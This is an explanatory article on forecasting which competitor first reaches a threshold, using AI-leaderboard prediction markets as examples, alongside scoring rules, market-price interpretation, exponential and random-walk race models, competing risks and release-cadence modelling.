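# Forecasting which of many competitors will be first to reach a threshold

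## What a race question asks

A race question asks which of several competitors will be first to reach a stated threshold, meaning a fixed condition that anyone can check. Most race questions also have a closing date. The competitors might be companies trying to reach a test score, laboratories seeking the same patent, or teams pursuing the same prize. Forecasters answer with a probability for each competitor. Some also trade on their answers in prediction markets, where contracts pay one dollar if a stated event happens.

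In January 2026, traders in one such market gave Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, about a 2.5% chance of being the first AI developer to reach a score of 1500 on a public leaderboard, and it was the first to do so.

Events with a true probability of 2.5% happen about once in forty tries, so the traders may have been unlucky. They may also have misjudged the race in a way that other forecasters could avoid. Telling which happened requires being precise about the question, because people often answer a similar one instead.

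### Three questions that sound alike

A race question asks which competitor will be first to reach a threshold. The answer depends on the order in which competitors reach it, and possibly none will. Asking who will lead on a given date is also a forecast, but it nearly always has a winner because someone is ahead on any given day. Who leads now is a matter of record.

The current leader, the first competitor to reach the threshold and the leader at the deadline can all be different. In a hypothetical race, three companies, Ash, Birch and Cedar, build systems that are scored on a public test, and the question is which will first reach 1500 by 30 June. On 1 January, Ash has 1485, Birch 1475 and Cedar 1460. Ash has just released a system and will not release another until August. Birch will release one in April that should score about 1505, and Cedar will release one in June that should score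 about 1520. If all goes as expected, Ash leads on 1 January, Birch reaches 1500 first and Cedar leads on 30 June.

Now suppose Birch's April release has a 60% chance of reaching 1500 and Cedar's June release has an independent 80% chance. Birch is then first with probability 0.60. Cedar is first only if Birch misses and Cedar does not, which has probability 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32. Ash has no chance of being first, and the remaining 0.08 is the "none" outcome, in which no competitor reaches the threshold before the closing date. Cedar is therefore more likely than Birch to reach 1500 by the end of June, but only about half as likely to get there first.

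Ash is the leader here, meaning the competitor now ahead on the measured quantity, while Birch is the favourite, meaning the competitor most likely to reach the threshold first. The leader is often also the favourite, which is probably why people treat the two as the same thing.

Traders and experts disagreed about which company's model would top the coding table of the LiveBench test on 31 December 2026, the subject of a market on Kalshi, a US prediction exchange. According to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), an August article from a Taiwanese news service, Anthropic led the table with 85.99 points and OpenAI's best model had 83.94. Traders priced Anthropic near 60 cents. A panel of eight experts gave Anthropic a median chance of 35.0% and OpenAI 36.7%, and seven of the eight cited the same reason, that OpenAI had not yet released a version of GPT-5.6 under Codex, its brand for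 coding models. With only eight experts, the 1.7-point difference between their medians is too small to rely on. The gap between the traders' 60 and the experts' 35 for Anthropic is much more significant, and it comes largely from how much weight each group put on the current table.

That Kalshi contract was about who will lead on a given date, as are most of the popular AI markets. *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) reported on 13 October 2026 that traders on Polymarket, another large exchange, gave Google a 70% chance of having the best AI model at the end of the month and Anthropic 23%. With eighteen days left, the outcome depends mostly on who already leads and who is about to release something, so Google could win without improving at all.

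Another variant looks even more like a race. Struct, a site that tracks prediction-market trades, lists a contract that pays if a company holds the highest score "for any amount of time" before 30 June 2026. Several companies can do that in turn, so their probabilities can correctly add up to well over 100%, whereas only one competitor can reach a threshold first.

### What the question has to specify

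A loosely worded race question leaves people arguing about the result after it has happened. The rules of the market on reaching 1500, which appear in Accrue's *Which company's AI will first hit 1500 on Chatbot Arena*, a page on a site that lists such contracts, are a decent model of how to prevent this:

- They list the competitors: eight named companies, plus 22 blank slots with labels such as "Company D", apparently to leave room for newcomers.
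- An "Other" outcome wins if the first company across the line is not on the list.
- The threshold is an Arena score of 1500 or more. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where people compare pairs of answers from AI models without knowing which model wrote which, and the score is a rating computed from their votes.
- The measuring source is Arena's own leaderboard, with a setting called style control switched off. If the site goes down the market waits, and if it vanishes for good another credible source takes its place.
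- The closing date is 30 June 2026, at 11:59 pm Eastern time.
- If nobody reaches 1500 by then, the outcome "None by June 30" wins.

The list lacks a rule for ties. Two companies could appear above 1500 in the same leaderboard update, and the rules would not determine which was first.

Each of these parts can decide who gets paid. For example, Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January?* and *Which company has the top AI model end of January?* cover two markets settled by the same leaderboard at noon on the same day. One market uses the leaderboard with style control off and the other with it on, so a company could win one and lose the other. Style control is a statistical adjustment that tries to remove the effect of an answer's length and formatting on people's votes.

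A race question needs a rule for ties. In the 2024 World Blitz chess championship, the organisers declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners, but Polymarket's framework could mark only one outcome as true (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025, *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*). Newer rules try to cover every case. Orrery's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* compares companies by leaderboard rank, then by Arena score including its unrounded digits, then by alphabetical order of name, so Google would beat xAI if they were still tied. Alphabetical order is arbitrary, but a forecaster can account for it. The contract on holding first place for any amount of time counts a tie as a win.

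The Kalshi coding market had no "other" outcome, so all nine contracts would pay nothing if an unlisted company finished first. This was a realistic possibility because Abacus.AI, which had no contract, was in fifth place, 3.5 points behind the leader. The panel put 9.5% on an unlisted winner. Anyone who spread 100% across the nine listed companies was overestimating their combined chance of winning.

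"None" can be the most likely outcome. In mid-2026, Accrue showed traders pricing a market on the first company to reach 1550 during 2026 at 63.5% for none, 24.0% for Anthropic, 6.0% for Google and 3.8% for OpenAI. Anthropic's 24% was its chance of crossing the line first and in time. If some company did cross in time, Anthropic's chance of being first was about 66% (24.0 out of roughly 36.5). People who say that a company "will probably get there first" often mean this conditional probability but bet as if it were the unconditional one.

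### Hazard, calibration and scores

Forecasters use a hazard rate to describe how soon a competitor is likely to cross the threshold. It is the chance of crossing per unit of time, given that the competitor has not yet crossed. At a hazard rate of 10% a month, the chance of not having crossed after six months is 0.9^6, or 0.53, so the chance of having crossed is 47%. This is less than 60% because each month's 10% applies only to the cases in which the competitor has not yet crossed.

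Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a market is well calibrated, events it gives a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time (essay in the magazine Asterisk, 2026). EconoTimes' *Study of Limitless Contracts Finds Prices Matched Outcomes* (2026) reports that the firm Tiger Research checked this on 2,681 settled contracts from an exchange called Limitless. In nine of ten price bands, the share that paid out was within four percentage points of the quoted odds. That is good calibration, but on a fairly easy test, because the quotes were from the day before settlement and about 85% of the contracts were on sports.

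A single event can provide very little evidence about calibration. Asterisk describes a 2021 Kalshi contract on whether weekly German COVID cases would pass 35,000, which traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit and then paid out. That price may have been a mistake, but if outcomes priced at 3% never happened, traders would be pricing them too high.

People grade individual forecasts with scoring rules such as the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the result. The result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and a lower score is better. A forecast of 2.5% for something that happens scores (1 − 0.025)², or 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. For a race with several possible outcomes, the score is the sum of the squared gaps for all of them.

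The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. For 2.5% that is −3.69, against −0.69 for a coin flip, and higher is better. Both rules reward honest forecasts. If the true chance is p and the forecaster states r, the expected Brier score is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which is smallest when r equals p. But the rules score long shots differently. If traders had given the winner 0.25% instead of 2.5%, the Brier score would have moved only from 0.95 to 0.995, while the log score would have dropped from −3.69 to −5.99. Since most entrants in a race with many competitors are long shots, the choice of rule can change which forecaster looks best.

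### Reading a price as a probability

A contract that pays one dollar and costs 23 cents is worth buying for someone who thinks the event has more than a 23% chance, and worth selling for someone who thinks it has less, which is why people read the price as a probability. In practice they use the midpoint between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell. If those are 2 and 5 cents, the midpoint gives a loose estimate of 3.5%. The Kalshi coding market had no offers to buy contracts on DeepSeek, Alibaba or Baidu.

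The theory behind the intuition is less secure than its everyday use suggests. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, asked what justifies it when traders disagree. Suppose traders don't mind risk and each stakes all of an equal budget. At a price of 33 cents, a buyer's budget covers twice as many contracts as a seller's, since the seller risks 67 cents on each, so the market balances only if there are twice as many sellers as buyers. An observer can then infer from the price that two thirds of traders think the chance is below 33%, but not what traders believe on average.

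In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) replied with a model of more cautious traders, whose satisfaction grows with the logarithm of their wealth. At price π, a trader with wealth y and belief q buys y(q − π) / (π(1 − π)) contracts, or sells if this number is negative. Purchases must equal sales, so if wealth is unrelated to belief, the price equals the average belief. Otherwise, it equals the average belief weighted by wealth.

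With other plausible attitudes to risk, the price differs from traders' average belief, typically by less than a percentage point when beliefs are moderately spread. The gap is small for prices between about 20 and 80 cents and largest near zero and one dollar. This matters for the Anthropic contract, because an error of one point is trivial at 50% and very large at 2.5%. Even when the price matches what traders believe, the traders can be wrong.

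If a list of outcomes covers every possibility and only one can happen, a set containing one "Yes" contract on each outcome pays exactly one dollar, so the prices should sum to one dollar. Saguillo and colleagues describe the trading that should keep the sum there. When the sum is below a dollar, a trader buys the full set and waits for the payout. When it is above, the trader buys "No" on every outcome, and all but one of those pay. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, found that this works imperfectly on Polymarket. After accounting for fees and available quantities, sets priced too low were more common than sets priced too high, because a trader who buys a full "Yes" set has money locked up until settlement, while the exchange lets holders of "No" contracts convert them at once. Displayed prices can still total more than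 a dollar because of spreads, fees and old trades.

The probabilities of all the outcomes must total 100%. If the market prices don't, the simple fix is to divide each price by their sum. Suppose Ash trades at 12 cents, Birch at 48, Cedar at 36 and "none" at 24. These add up to 120, so dividing each by 1.2 gives 10%, 40%, 30% and 20%. Reading Birch's price directly as a probability would overstate its chance by eight percentage points.

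Dividing each price by the total lowers every price by the same proportion. This removes too little from the long shots if traders overprice those in particular, a pattern known as the favourite-longshot bias. Scaling the prices to 100% also requires a complete list of outcomes. In the Kalshi coding market, the nine prices should be scaled to sum to about 90.5% if one accepts the panel's estimate for unlisted companies.

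### What makes a race hard to forecast

In real races, forecasters have to estimate the release dates and odds that were given in the invented one, and four things make this difficult.

There are usually many rivals. The field, meaning all competitors other than the one under discussion, can have a good chance of including the winner even when each member's chance is small. Ten companies that each have a 4% chance of being first have a 40% chance between them, which is more than many favourites have.

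Rivals also release results at intervals, so a company's hazard rate is close to zero for months and then jumps on the day of a release. This is how Ash can be in the lead and still have no chance of reaching the threshold first.

A public score shows what a company had when it last published. The company may have something much better by now, but outsiders can only guess at it from the company's past habits, rumours and hiring.

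The deadline also changes the answer, even when the competitors stay the same. If the question closes on 31 March, none of the three invented companies releases anything in time, so "none" is certain. If it closes on 31 May, Birch has a 60% chance of winning and "none" has 40%. With a 30 June deadline, most of that 40% goes to Cedar. With a 30 September deadline, Ash's August release also counts, but Ash has at most an 8% chance of winning.

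## Probability models of who crosses first

The simplest model of a race gives each competitor a constant hazard rate. If that rate is λ, the chance that a competitor has not crossed by time t is e^(−λt), which is why statisticians call the model an exponential race. Because the rate applies continuously rather than once a month, a rate of 0.10 a month means a 9.5% chance of crossing in the first month.

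### The exponential race

Suppose the competitors' rates add up to Λ, and their crossing times are independent of each other. For competitor i to win at a particular moment t, nobody can have crossed before t, which has probability e^(−Λt), and i must cross in the next instant dt, which has probability λᵢ dt. Multiplying these and adding up over all possible moments gives

P(i is first) = λᵢ / Λ

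so a competitor's chance of winning is its share of the total rate. If the race closes at time T, the adding stops there:

P(i is first by T) = (λᵢ / Λ) × (1 − e^(−ΛT))

The remaining probability, e^(−ΛT), belongs to the "none" outcome.

Suppose four rivals have monthly rates of 0.10, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.03, which add up to 0.24, and the current leader's rate is 0.10.

| Competitor | Monthly rate | First, no deadline | First within six months | Crosses within six months, first or not |
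|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.10 | 41.7% | 31.8% | 45.1% |
| Second | 0.06 | 25.0% | 19.1% | 30.2% |
| Third | 0.05 | 20.8% | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Fourth | 0.03 | 12.5% | 9.5% | 16.5% |
| None | | 0% | 23.7% | |

The leader wins 42% of the time with no deadline and 32% of the time with a six-month limit. Under the limit it is still the most likely single winner, but its rivals together win 44.5% of the time. As with Cedar in the earlier example, the leader's chance of crossing in time is higher than its chance of being first, here by 13 percentage points.

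In this model, who wins doesn't depend on when the race ends. The leader wins 42% of the races that finish in the first week and 42% of those that finish in the fifth year. This holds even if the rates vary over time, provided they all rise and fall by the same factor. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) shows this for two competitors. An industry-wide slowdown in the summer therefore makes it more likely that no one crosses by the deadline, but doesn't change anyone's share of the wins. The shares do change when one competitor's rate changes relative to the others, which happens when a release date arrives or when firms respond to each other's progress.

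Forecasters can also use the formula in reverse, to get rates from probabilities. *Faster identification of faster Formula 1 drivers via time-rank duality* (2023) converts bookmakers' odds into win probabilities that sum to one, then into rates for exponential finishing times. Forecasters can do the same with the market on the first company to reach 1550, where "none" was at 63.5%. If six months remained, the total rate was −ln(0.635)/6, or 0.076 a month, and Anthropic's share of that, about 66%, gives it a rate of 0.050.

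### When entrants join, leave or finish second

The share formula also appears in the psychology of choice, where Luce proposed in 1959 that the probability of choosing an option from a menu is its weight divided by the total weight of all the options. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the two models are equivalent for any number of competitors, since ranking independent exponential times from shortest to longest gives exactly Luce's probabilities.

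Luce's rule implies that the odds of one option against another do not depend on what else is available, a property that *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) calls odds independence. In the four-rival race, the leader's odds against the second competitor are 10 to 6 whoever else takes part. If the second competitor withdraws, the others share its 25% chance of winning in proportion to their rates, and the leader's chance rises from 42% to 56%. If instead a newcomer enters with a rate of 0.06, the leader's chance falls to 33%.

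The share formula is reasonable when the newcomer has nothing in common with any existing competitor. But if the newcomer builds on the second competitor's published method, so that the two tend to succeed at about the same time, it should take most of its wins from that competitor. The share formula then lowers everyone else's chances too much.

Horse racing gives the rule a harder test, because a race has a full finishing order as well as a winner. Harville (2008), in *Assigning Probabilities to the Outcomes of Multi-Entry Competitions*, a paper first published in 1973, computed the probability of every finishing order from the win probabilities alone and applied the method to 335 thoroughbred races. If horse i wins with probability pᵢ, the chance that i finishes first and j second is

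pᵢ × pⱼ / (1 − pᵢ)

This is the same as removing the winner and running a new race among the others. It is correct for exponential times because each competitor's rate stays constant however long the race has lasted.

In 1990 Stern proposed a more general model, in which competitors score points at random moments and the first to reach r points wins. The exponential race is the case r = 1. Luck matters less as r grows. If two competitors score at rates of 0.10 and 0.06, the faster one has a 62.5% chance of scoring each new point, and so of winning a race to one point. Its chance of winning a race to four points is 76%. A small r suits a race that a single breakthrough would settle, such as finding a proof, and a larger r suits a threshold that takes many separate improvements to reach.

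Lo and Bacon-Shone (1992), in *An Approximation to Ordering Probabilities of Multi-Entry Competitions*, used win probabilities from the betting to compare how well these models predicted the first three finishers in horse races. They judged each model by its log-likelihood, the sum of its log scores over all the races. In Japan, the model with r = 4 did best, beating the exponential model by 27 points. In Hong Kong and at the Meadowlands track in New Jersey, a model with normally distributed times, the limit of Stern's model as r becomes very large, did best, beating the exponential model by 21 and 53 points respectively.

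The exponential model gives strong horses too much chance of second place when they don't win. Lo and Bacon-Shone found that raising each win probability to the power 0.76 before rescaling largely fixes this. If the leader wins the four-rival race, the correction changes the second competitor's chance of finishing next from 43% to 41%, and the weakest competitor's from 21% to 24%. Because these changes are small, the exponential model is a tolerable first approximation if its input win probabilities are good.

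### Progress that drifts and wobbles

The exponential race model does not use competitors' scores, so a competitor five points short of the threshold has the same chance of crossing it in the next month as when it was fifty points short, unless the forecaster changes the competitor's rate by hand.

A more natural model follows the score itself. Let a competitor's score after t months be

X(t) = x + μt + σW(t)

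where x is today's score, μ is the trend in points per month, and σ is the size of the random movement. W is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk whose change over t months averages zero and has a standard deviation of √t. The competitor crosses at the first-passage time, the moment when X first reaches the threshold.

Lee and Whitmore (2007), in *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis*, reviewed models of this kind for the failure of equipment and the progress of disease, where researchers often see only the moment of failure and never the underlying process. If the threshold is d points away and the trend points towards it, the first-passage time follows an inverse Gaussian distribution with mean d/μ and shape d²/σ², a result that *Joint Modeling of Multiple Longitudinal Biomarkers and Survival Outcomes via Threshold Regression* (2025) uses for patients' health. The probability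 of having crossed by time t is

F(t) = Φ((μt − d) / (σ√t)) + e^(2μd/σ²) × Φ((−d − μt) / (σ√t))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. The first term is the chance of being above the threshold at time t. The second covers the cases in which the score crossed earlier and then fell back.

To turn this into a race, let fᵢ(t) be the probability density of competitor i crossing at time t, and let Fᵢ(t) be the probability that it has crossed by then. Competitor i wins at t if it crosses then and no rival has crossed yet. If the competitors are independent, the density of a win by i at t is fᵢ(t) multiplied by 1 − Fⱼ(t) for every rival j. Psychologists use the same formula to model quick decisions as a race between possible responses, as in Visalli, Calistroni and colleagues (2024), *A computational framework for integrating Predictive processes with evidence Accumulation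 Models (PAM)*. Some of their experiments have a time limit, and Liu, Fengler and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inference in First Passage Time Models*, calculate the probability that the process reaches no boundary before time runs out, which is the "none" outcome in a race question.

### How safe a lead is

A lead loses value as the time left grows, and random-walk models show how quickly. Clauset, Kogan and Redner (2015), in *Safe Leads and Lead Changes in Competitive Team Sports*, treated the score difference between two equally strong teams as a random walk. They called a lead safe if the other team never draws level again. With a lead of L and time τ left, the probability that it is safe is

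Q = erf(L / √(4Dτ))

where D measures how fast the gap wanders, its variance growing by 2D per unit of time. The error function, erf, has a simple meaning here. Divide the lead by the standard deviation of the gap's random movement over the time left, √(2Dτ), and call the result k. Q is then the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls within k standard deviations of its mean.

The square root arises because good and bad months partly cancel, so the variance of the total movement grows in proportion to time and the standard deviation grows with the square root of time. With four times as much time left, the typical movement is twice as large, and a team needs twice the lead to be equally safe. Clauset and colleagues calculated that in professional basketball a 10-point lead is 90% safe with 7.87 minutes left, and an 18-point lead is 90% safe at half-time, with 24 minutes left.

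A lead is safe if the other team never draws level, which is a stricter condition than finishing ahead. If evenly matched teams do draw level, each is equally likely to finish ahead, so a team whose lead is 90% safe wins 95% of the time. The 95% is the right probability for a contract on who leads on a given date, while the 90% applies to whether a leader will keep its place throughout.

Clauset and colleagues checked the formula against about 40,000 games in four North American sports competitions. It was accurate for basketball and hockey, and in basketball it never overstated a lead's safety by more than 6.2%. In college football, small leads were much safer than the formula predicted. The researchers suggested this was because college teams differ widely in strength, so the team in front is often the better one.

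They also derived a version for unequal teams, in which the result depends on a combination of the lead, the difference in strength and the amount of randomness. When the stronger team is ahead and that combination is large enough, almost any lead is safe. A weaker team needs a big lead or very little time left to be safe. A company is in the weaker team's position if it leads because it released a product last week, but a rival has been improving faster for a year. *A generative approach to frame-level multi-competitor races* (2023) similarly reports a simulation in which a horse running around fifth to seventh early on still had a high probability of finishing near the front.

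### One leader against four rivals

Suppose a leader is 15 points ahead of each rival, all competitors have the same trend, and five months remain. Each competitor's score also moves randomly, independently of the others, with a standard deviation that is 15 points after one month and grows with the square root of time.

With one rival, both scores change randomly, so the gap between them after five months has a standard deviation of 15 × √2 × √5, or about 47 points. The lead is about a third of that, which gives the leader a 62% chance of finishing ahead. That chance would be 76% with one month left and 56% with twenty. The chance that the rival never draws level during the five months is only 25%.

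Against four such rivals, the leader finishes first only about 32% of the time, and each rival finishes first about 17% of the time. The leader is still the favourite by a wide margin, but a forecaster choosing between the leader and the four rivals combined should choose the rivals.

The leader has a 32% chance of beating all four rivals. Multiplying the four 62% chances together gives only 15%, because it treats the comparisons as independent when all of them involve the leader's own score. If the leader has a good five months, it probably beats everyone, and if it has a bad five months, it probably loses to several. The 32% is the chance that all four rivals fall short of the leader's score, averaged over the scores the leader might get.

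The chance of never losing the lead shrinks faster still. *Ordering of Random Walks* (ben-Avraham, Johnson and colleagues) found that for identical random walkers over long periods, it falls in proportion to t^(−1/2) with one rival, t^(−3/4) with two and about t^(−0.913) with three. *Ordering statistics of 4 random walkers on the line* (2018) refined the last exponent to −0.9129. Making the period four times as long cuts the chance to 50%, 35% and 28% of its previous value with one, two and three rivals. The first paper also found that, over long periods, a competitor's chance of never taking the lead falls at the same rate whether it starts second or last. The value of a contract that pays if a company holds first place for any amount of time depends on this chance, and over a long enough period even the company in last place has a serious chance of taking the lead.

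A race to a threshold gives the leader slightly better odds than a race to be ahead on a date. If the threshold is 30 points above the leader and 45 above each rival, and everyone has a trend of 3 points a month, then within five months the leader crosses first about 36% of the time, each rival about 13%, and nobody crosses about 11% of the time. The leader wins 53% of the races that end in the first two months and 30% of those that end later, whereas in the exponential race those two figures would be equal. When scores are public, an early finish favours whoever is ahead, and each month without a winner makes it more likely that others have caught up.

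### Steady and erratic competitors

Random movement helps a competitor whose trend is too slow to reach the threshold in time. Suppose two competitors are both 30 points short with five months left, and both are gaining 3 points a month, so each should end up 15 points short. If one has random movement of 5 points per square-root month and the other has 15, their chances of crossing in time are 13% and 53%.

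If both are only 5 points short, the steady one has a 94% chance and the erratic one 93%. Their average progress is enough to take them across, so the extra movement no longer helps. A forecaster who ranks competitors by average progress will therefore underrate erratic ones when the threshold is far off, as it often is when race questions open.

Part of the erratic competitor's advantage depends on assuming that any momentary peak counts as reaching the threshold. A brief peak might count on a live rating, but if scores appear only when a company releases something, a peak between releases does not.

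### Shocks that hit everyone

The models so far assume that chance affects each competitor independently. In real races, competitors often depend on the same suppliers and published research, and the test can change for all of them at once.

Movements shared by all competitors don't affect who is ahead. Suppose half of the variance in each of five competitors' scores comes from a movement common to all of them. The gaps between their scores then vary less, so the leader's chance of keeping its 15-point lead and finishing ahead rises from 62% to 67% against one rival and from 32% to 38% against four.

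The leader's chances also depend on which competitors move together, so the number of rivals is a poor measure of the strength of the field. If the four rivals all rely on the same open research and rise and fall together, while the leader moves independently, they are in effect one rival, and the leader finishes ahead of all of them 62% of the time.

Shared shocks to speed increase the chance that no one reaches the threshold in time ("none"). In the earlier example of four rivals with rates adding up to 0.24, if the whole field is equally likely to run at half speed or one and a half times normal speed for the six months, the average speed is unchanged. But the chance of "none" rises from 24% to 30%, because a slow spell adds more to the chance of an unfinished race than a fast spell removes. The leader still wins 42% of the races that finish, so its chance of being first in time drops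 from 32% to 29%.

### What a record of winners leaves open

Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that records of only the winner and the first crossing time in past races are not enough to estimate how much competitors' times depend on each other, however many races they cover.

He wrote about animals exposed to several causes of death. Each cause would kill the animal at some time if it acted alone, but researchers see only the earliest of these times and the cause responsible. A race has the same structure if the record stops when the first competitor crosses the threshold.

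Suppose we knew the date and winner of every race in an endless series. For each point in time, we could calculate the rate at which each competitor wins the races still open. Tsiatis showed that a model of independent competitors with these hazard rates reproduces the record of dates and winners exactly, however strongly the real competitors' times depended on each other. So when a model with independent competitors fits past races well, this is no evidence that they were independent.

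His worked example shows how large the error can be. Two causes have true rates of 0.1 and 0.2, and when one is late the other tends to be early. The first, acting alone, would have occurred by time 10 in 63% of cases. An analyst who assumed independence but made no other mistakes would estimate 86% if the dependence were mild and 99.8% if it were strong.

When shocks hit every competitor, the error goes in the opposite direction, and the same analyst's estimate is too low. In the four-rival race with shared fast and slow spells, the leader would cross within six months 43% of the time if it ran alone, but the analyst would estimate 39%.

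A model that fits the record of past races but treats the competitors' times as independent gives the right probabilities for who will be first in another race like them, even if the times are in fact related. But if a competitor withdraws, merges with another or loses its funding, the new probabilities depend on how the remaining competitors' times are related, and two models that fit the past record equally well can give different probabilities.

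Extra information can help, at the price of extra assumptions:

- Heckman and Honoré (1989), in *The identifiability of the competing risks model*, gave conditions under which data on things that influence the competitors' times overcome the problem.
- *Identifiability and estimation of the competing risks model under exclusion restrictions* (2023) uses something that affects one competitor's time and not another's. A fire at one firm's only factory might qualify, if the rival didn't speed up or slow down in response.
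- *On the identifiability of copulas in bivariate competing risks models* (2013) assumes that the form of the dependence belongs to a known family. If each competitor's own distribution is also known, the record then determines how strong the dependence is for many common families.

*A single risk approach to the semiparametric copula competing risks model* (Lo, 2022) notes that a wrong guess about the strength of the dependence between competing risks can bias the estimates considerably.

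Researchers disagree about whether such assumptions can be tested. *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* (2026) argues that any restriction strong enough to give more informative results is untestable. But *Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates* (2026) derives a test that can reject the assumptions, though passing it doesn't prove them true. The test uses two outside influences, each of which shifts one competitor's time but not the other's.

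Technology races often provide more data than Tsiatis's animals did. The losers usually carry on, so the dates of the second and third crossings may be available, along with all competitors' scores along the way. The later dates need careful interpretation, because a rival that has just lost may give up or speed up to catch the winner.

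## Release intervals, hidden progress and deadlines in a model

In the random-walk model, everyone can see a competitor's score from day to day. The models below replace that assumption with releases at intervals, then add both a deadline and hidden progress between releases. Numbers without a named source are invented.

### Scores that move only at releases

Suppose company A has a score of 1480, company B has 1465, and the threshold is 1500. Each company releases a new system every four months. A released one today. B's last release was three and a half months ago, so its next is due in two weeks. The gain from each release is normally distributed, with a mean of 40 points and a standard deviation of 20.

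B needs 35 points. Its chance of gaining at least that much is Φ((40 − 35)/20), or Φ(0.25), which is 0.60. A needs only 20 points, and its next release will supply them with probability 0.84, but that release is four months away. A therefore gets a turn only if B misses. If the race closes in six months, it goes like this:

| Month | Release | Chance that this release is the first to cross |
|---|---|---|
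| 0.5 | B | 60% |
| 4 | A | 34% |
| 4.5 | B again | 5.5% |
| | No one crosses in time | 1% |

B wins about 65% of the time and A, the leader, about 34%. A would win about 78% of the time in the random-walk model with the same average pace, 10 points a month, and a standard deviation of 10 points after one month. In both models A leads by 15 points and the two companies are equally good at making progress, so the whole difference comes from the release schedules. If the companies swapped schedules, so that A's release was two weeks away and B had just released, A would win about 90% of the time.

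A forecaster should therefore ask who releases next before asking who is ahead.

The continuous formula, once corrected, is still useful when a competitor has many releases ahead. The same problem arises in finance with barrier options, contracts whose payoff depends on whether a price ever touches a set level, when the price is checked only at set times. Broadie, Glasserman and Kou (1997), in *A Continuity Correction for Discrete Barrier Options*, showed that the continuous formula becomes very accurate if the barrier is moved further away. For a score that changes by addition, the shift is about 0.58 times the standard deviation of the gain between two checks. Here that is 0.58 × 20, or roughly 12 points, so the formula would use a gap of 32 points for A instead of 20.

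When only one release remains, the correction lowers the probability too much. The continuous formula gives A a 92% chance of crossing within four months and the corrected one gives 76%, but the correct figure is the 84% above. When only two or three releases remain before the closing date, listing them, as in the table, is easier and safer.

### Regular and irregular releases

B's two-week wait depends on B keeping to its release cadence, the typical interval between its public releases. Whether a company that has been quiet for a long time is likely to release soon depends on how its intervals vary, a question seismologists have studied for earthquakes. Sornette and Knopoff, in *The Paradox of the expected Time until the Next Earthquake*, showed that the expected remaining wait can shrink, stay the same or grow as the quiet period lengthens. It stays the same if the intervals follow an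 exponential distribution, eventually shrinks if very long intervals are rarer than under that distribution, and grows if they are more common.

The table gives the average remaining wait, in months, for four companies whose releases are all four months apart on average.

| Pattern of intervals | Just released | Quiet for 3.5 months | Quiet for 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly four months | 4 | 0.5 | already overdue |
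| Anywhere from two to six months, all equally likely | 4 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| Memoryless | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Mostly short, with a few very long gaps (a power law) | 4 | 5.75 | 6.5 |

If B's releases are memoryless, it might release nothing in the next four months or release twice. B's chance of crossing before A's next release drops from 60% to 47%, and A's chance of being first at month four rises to 44%. Most of B's advantage came from the assumption that its next release was nearly due.

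Forecasters rarely have enough past intervals to tell these patterns apart. The last two rows of the table differ mainly in how often very long gaps occur, and a company with five past releases may not have had such a gap yet. Sornette and Knopoff warn of the same problem with earthquakes, where the forecast depends on the tail of the distribution and there are hardly any observations in the tail.

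Sornette and Knopoff also point out that the time since the last event is irrelevant in a memoryless process only if the average rate is known. If the rate has to be estimated, a long silence is evidence that it is lower than it seemed. Suppose a company's three past intervals were four months each and it has now been quiet for eight. Sornette and Knopoff average the current gap in with the others, which gives (12 + 8)/4, or five months. The more usual method treats the current gap as unfinished and divides by only the three completed intervals, which gives 20/3, or nearly seven months.

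Earthquake research is also a reason to be wary of calling a release "overdue". The seismic gap hypothesis holds that the danger on a fault grows with the time since its last large earthquake. Kagan and Jackson (1991), in *Seismic Gap Hypothesis*, tested forecasts based on it against more than 40 large earthquakes around the Pacific in the ten years after one of the forecasts. They rejected the idea that a long quiet period raises the risk. Companies have product cycles and budgets, so their releases are probably more regular than earthquakes, but this needs checking against each company's own record. A later section measures the release intervals of the main AI developers.

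A new entrant may have no past releases. Laplace's rule estimates the chance of success on the next trial as (S + 1)/(T + 2), after S successes in T trials. For a company that has worked for a year without releasing anything, the rule gives a 32% chance of a release in the next six months if each trial is a month, and 25% if each trial is half a year. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* removes this dependence on trial length. With no releases in a period T, the chance of none in a further period t is 1/(1 + t/T). For the company above, this is 1/(1 + 0.5), or 67%, so the chance of a release is 33%.

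### A public score as an old reading

B's public score was measured three and a half months ago, and B has been improving its system ever since. B's hidden progress is the improvement it has made but not yet shown.

Chess ratings have to deal with old readings too. In Mark Glickman's Glicko system, each player has a rating and a ratings deviation, or RD, which measures how uncertain the rating is. As Glickman, in *Glicko-Boost*, describes it, the original system increases the RD every month by the formula

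new RD = √(RD² + c²)

where c is a constant. Playing games brings the RD down again. In one of his examples from a later version, the passage of a month takes a player's RD from 71.0 to 73.3, and at that rate a year without games would take it to about 95. The site Chess.com, which uses Glicko, gives the reason in its help page *How do ratings work on Chess.com*: it can't tell whether an absent player has been practising elsewhere.

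A model of a technology race also needs to include expected progress since the last public score, because companies working on a problem usually get better at it, while an absent chess player may not. Let s be a company's last public score, e the score's measurement error in points, and a the score's age in months. If private progress averages μ points a month, with random movement of σ points per square-root month, the best estimate of the company's private level today is s + μa, with a standard deviation of √(e² + σ²a).

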